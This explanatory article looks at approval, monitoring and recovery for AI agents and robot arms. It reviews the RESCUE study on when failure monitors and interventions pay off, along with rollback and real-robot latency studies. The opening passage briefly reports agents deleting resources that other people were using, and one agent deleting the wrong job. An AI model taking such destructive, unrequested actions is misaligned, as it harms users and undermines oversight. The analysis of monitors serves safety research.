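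The objection is that agents misjudge what they can undo. One cause of dangerous actions that Anthropic lists is that an agent mistakes a resource other people are using for one that is only for testing. In one case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. An agent that is wrong about what it is deleting will probably also be wrong about whether anyone can restore it. If the agent decides when to ask for approval, it will fail to ask just when the user needs it to, as it would have for some of the deleted databases.

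This is a strong argument against relying on the agent's own label. Labels set by an engineer, as in Bhadane and colleagues' controller, work for a tool that only makes payments, but not for a command line, which can either list files or erase a disk.

Another model could do the sorting, but it would also make errors. Yan had one classify tools from their descriptions and simulated a ban on each type of action. The bans missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised needless interruptions to 7%. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) adds that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain.

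The most sensible approach is probably to have ordinary software treat any action as irreversible unless it can confirm that a saved copy exists. This would produce more than three prompts a day, but far fewer than 100. Actions that send data outside would still need approval. Each prompt should also state what the user could lose. "Delete 40,000 customer records, no backup found" is much easier to judge than a line of code. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise recommends showing whether an action is recoverable.

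Companies seem to have put more effort into approval than into recovery. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports a small survey of 25 technology and security leaders. Of the 19 who had agents in production, none let them take high-risk actions without human involvement. Only four of the 25 had tested what they would do if an agent caused an incident, and 11 admitted gaps in their ability to reconstruct what their agents had done.

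## Comparing responses to the same alarm in robots

If a real robot arm stops after an alarm, its engineers don't learn whether it would have finished the task anyway, just as nobody learns what a software agent's command would have done if someone refuses it. The engineers also can't put a falling block back in the gripper to try another response. In a simulator, they can save the whole scene, try one response, return to the saved state and try another.

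Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared responses to the same alarm on a large scale in *RESCUE*. They tested two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The main tests used LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tasks with disturbances such as sensor noise. OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 of 481 tasks and π0.5 failed 55.

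### Restarting a run from its checkpoints

Each run could last up to 220 steps, and every failure was a run that hit this limit. The software saved the complete state of the robot, the scene and the model every eight or ten steps, whether or not a monitor had raised an alarm. The researchers later restarted runs from these checkpoints, with small random changes to the arm's movements, and tried two responses. In the first, the model continued. In the second, the arm began with a scripted recovery. It froze, and if the gripper was closed, it lowered itself and let go. Then it pulled back. The script used 20 or 30 of the remaining steps before the model took over again. The paper's charts label the second response "escalate", although no person took part.

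The researchers didn't need restarts to evaluate a third response, stopping the run and resetting the scene for a new attempt, because they could calculate its overhead from the logs. Across all conditions, they recorded 1,562 original runs and 128,340 restarts. They also replayed 3,000 checkpoints without new changes, and the arm followed its original path every time.

The first of the paper's two measures is the chance that the robot completes the task in the steps it has left. The researchers estimated this from four restarts per checkpoint, or 16 where the result was close. They deliberately rounded down, so two successes in four restarts, for example, didn't count as a 50% chance.

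The recoverability horizon is the latest checkpoint at which a given response still has at least a 50% chance of success. It depends on the response, the deadline, and the positions of the robot and objects. Giving π0.5 a fresh time allowance after each restart changed the verdict on 29 of its 55 failures. The recoverable period before the horizon can also have gaps. In 8 of 20 failures examined more closely, the chance of success with scripted recovery fell and later rose again.

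This table shows how many failed runs had at least one recoverable checkpoint. The last two rows cover an easier set of tasks, on which the researchers weakened the model by adding noise to its movements.

| Model | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable by script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5 | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, some noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, more noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

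For OpenVLA-OFT without the added noise, the script more than doubled the number of recoverable failures. It also moved the median horizon from step 44 to step 64, which gives a monitor more time to detect the problem. But 32 of the 66 failures had no recoverable checkpoint with either response, so even a perfectly timed alarm would probably not have saved those attempts.

The script made the weakened model perform worse. Random noise probably caused many of that model's failures, so it often succeeded if it just continued, and the script mostly wasted steps.

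### Two alarms in one failed run

The second measure is the expected cost of completing the task, which applies the expected-cost rule to all further steps, resets and new attempts. The researchers counted a reset as 1 and a typical successful run as 0.1. With OpenVLA-OFT, a typical success took 97 steps, so each step counts as about 0.001.

The paper plots one failed OpenVLA-OFT run in which step 48 was the last recoverable checkpoint. By step 56, restarts no longer succeeded often enough to count as recoverable. One monitor raises an alarm when the arm has barely moved for a while, and in failed runs it did so at step 133 on average. An alarm at step 133 of this run would have predicted the failure correctly, but 85 steps after the last recoverable checkpoint.

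The table gives the expected cost from the alarm onwards, using the paper's averages for OpenVLA-OFT. The 60% and 0% chances are assumptions for illustration.

| Alarm | Continue | Stop and reset |
|---|---|---|
| Step 133 of the failed run, with no chance of success left | 1.39 | 1.30 |
| Step 40 of the failed run, with a 60% chance of success | 0.63 | 1.30 |
| Step 62 of a run that would have succeeded at step 116 | 0.06 | 1.30 |

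The cost of resetting is always 1.30, which is 1 for the reset and about 0.30 for completing a task from a fresh start. Resetting is the right choice at step 133, but it saves only 0.09, the cost of 87 wasted steps, because the scene needed a reset in any case.

Resetting after an alarm at step 40 has twice the cost of continuing, because the robot would have succeeded more often than not if it had carried on from that point. This holds even though the alarm comes in time and looks accurate in hindsight, since the run did fail. The false alarm in the last row adds 1.24 to the cost, nearly 14 times what the late but correct alarm saves.

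A person watching the robot might not have done better than the monitor, because the best moment to act has usually passed by the time the robot drops an object. For OpenVLA-OFT, the horizon for continuing typically came about seven steps after the first attempt to grasp an object and 34 steps before the robot dropped it, in the runs where these events happened. The horizon comes so early that even alarms at random times came too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures, so a late alarm doesn't prove that a monitor is bad.

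*RESETTLE* (2026) describes similar cases with a recovery system that steps in when a robot model's proposed actions disagree. In one case, it stepped in only after a bowl had hit a drawer and fallen. In another, it stepped in after a failed grasp, but the robot ran out of steps before finishing. It never raised an alarm when the model picked up the wrong object, because the proposed actions all agreed.

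### Why false alarms outweighed the savings

Because most runs succeed, even a low false-alarm rate can cancel the savings. The share of successful runs that a monitor can afford to interrupt is

f* = p / (1 − p) × d × s / h,

where p is the share of runs that fail, d is the share of failures the monitor catches, s is the saving from stopping one of them early, and h is the extra cost of a false alarm. For the progress monitor on OpenVLA-OFT, this gives

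0.137 / 0.863 × 0.879 × 0.09 / 1.24 ≈ 1.0%.

In 1,000 runs, the monitor would catch about 121 of 137 failures and save as much time as 11 resets take. That saving would offset fewer than nine false alarms, but the monitor would raise about 63. Using it therefore added the time of 0.08 resets to each completed task, compared with never intervening. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would lose time overall if it interrupted more than 2.8% to 3.3% of successful runs.

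None of the other three kinds of monitor clearly lowered the cost in the main tests. One, which reads OpenVLA-OFT's internal signals, ranked failures well, but a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate interrupted 26.5% of successful runs on new data. A rule that stopped every run at step 168, whatever the robot was doing, came closer to breaking even than any monitor the researchers tested on OpenVLA-OFT.

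These monitors would have looked good in an ordinary evaluation. Standard measures of accuracy and timing favoured them in 61 of 75 comparisons, but on the cost measure they did not beat never intervening in any of 15. They looked good partly because every failed run lasted exactly 220 steps, so a program that only counted steps could separate failed runs from successful ones perfectly. When the researchers looked only at the early part of each run, the progress monitor's accuracy score fell from 0.979 to 0.637, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

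Changing the response helped more than changing the monitor. If a false alarm triggers the scripted recovery and the task still succeeds, the script's extra steps add only 0.02 to 0.03 to the cost. Using the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the monitors' excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but not enough to show that any of them was worth using in the main tests.

Alarms help more when failures are common. On the weakened model, the monitor that reads internal signals reduced the number of resets per completed task in three of six tests. The largest reduction, 0.04, came in a condition where 34% of runs failed.

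### Returning a robot to an earlier software version

*RESCUE* returns the whole simulated world to an earlier state. No real robot can do this, but it can go back to an earlier version of its software. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Governed Capability Evolution* on a simulated arm with separate modules for grasping, aligning and placing objects.

Researchers installed a new version of a module, then made the sensors noisy, delayed the arm's movements, moved the objects to unfamiliar positions, or did all three at once. A monitor tracked signs of trouble such as failed tasks, anomalies and rule warnings. If these crossed a threshold, the software restored the old version.

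Rollback succeeded in 191 of 240 attempts (79.6%), run in five sets of 48. The success rate varied only from 78.3% to 81.7% across the four kinds of change. Rollback succeeded as often under the combined change, which Qin and colleagues call the most challenging, as under sensor noise alone.

Success here means that the robot returned to a safe, working state, even if it failed the task. The paper reports that task success "partially recovers" after a rollback but gives no figure. The 79.6% therefore cannot be compared with the success rates in *RESCUE*, where success required finishing the task.

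It is also unclear how much restoring the old version helps when the new version isn't at fault. Rollback doesn't clean up a noisy sensor or speed up a slow arm, so in those cases it helps only if the old version copes better with the new conditions. The experiment didn't try other responses from the same starting state, such as keeping the new version but slowing the arm down. Qin and colleagues estimate that only 4.2% of recoveries would succeed without rollback, but they based this on the full system's logs instead of rerunning the test with rollback switched off.

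Their estimate of how much recovery checks help is more useful. Before installing a new version, the system checks whether it could still recover if that version failed. Without this check, the estimated success rate falls from 79.6% to 58.3%. A new grasping module might, for example, leave out an alignment step that the rollback procedure relies on, and engineers would want to discover that before installing it.

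### What the simulators leave out

A simulated robot can wait for a decision without anything else moving. *Recova* (2026) tested recovery on real robots, with an AI model monitoring pictures from four cameras. The model took a median of 4.5 seconds to decide whether to intervene. For a robot that takes 20 steps a second, that is 90 steps, while the median horizon for scripted recovery in *RESCUE* was step 64. The decision would typically come too late for such a robot, even if the monitor received its pictures at the first step.

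People usually take even longer to respond. Neither *RESCUE* nor the version-rollback experiment measured human response times, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their model of human oversight omits delayed approvals. At 20 steps a second, a whole run in *RESCUE* would last 11 seconds, less time than many people would need to look at a screen and understand the problem. An arm with a firm grip on a cup can hold still until someone answers, but the delay matters if the cup is slipping out of its gripper.

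The simulators also leave out physical damage. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a failed attempt on a real robot may break an object or leave the robot unable to continue its plan, and that resets often take human work. Adding damage to *RESCUE*'s formula can reverse its conclusion. If letting a failing run continue causes damage equivalent to 0.6 of a reset on average, and stopping at the alarm prevents all of it, the progress monitor would break even on OpenVLA-OFT despite its many false alarms. The case for never intervening therefore applies only to robots that can fail harmlessly, which excludes robots working near people.

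Rollback is harder on a real robot than in simulation. The simulator Qin and colleagues used restores a state instantly, but a real arm may be pressed against an object and have to move away safely. A companion paper, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a robot might retry a failed grasp by itself in simulation, but should perhaps pause and ask a person if it is holding something fragile.

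Stopping safely may prevent damage, but it leaves the task unfinished. If a robot stops while carrying a cup to the sink, someone still has to take the cup, put things back in place and restart the robot. *RESCUE* includes this work in its penalty of 1.30 for stopping and resetting, but it assumes that the next attempt is as likely to succeed as any other, which is 86% for OpenVLA-OFT. If the robot failed because of a noisy camera, it will have the same camera on its next attempt. Resetting it is then probably a waste of time, and someone has to fix the camera or do the task by hand.
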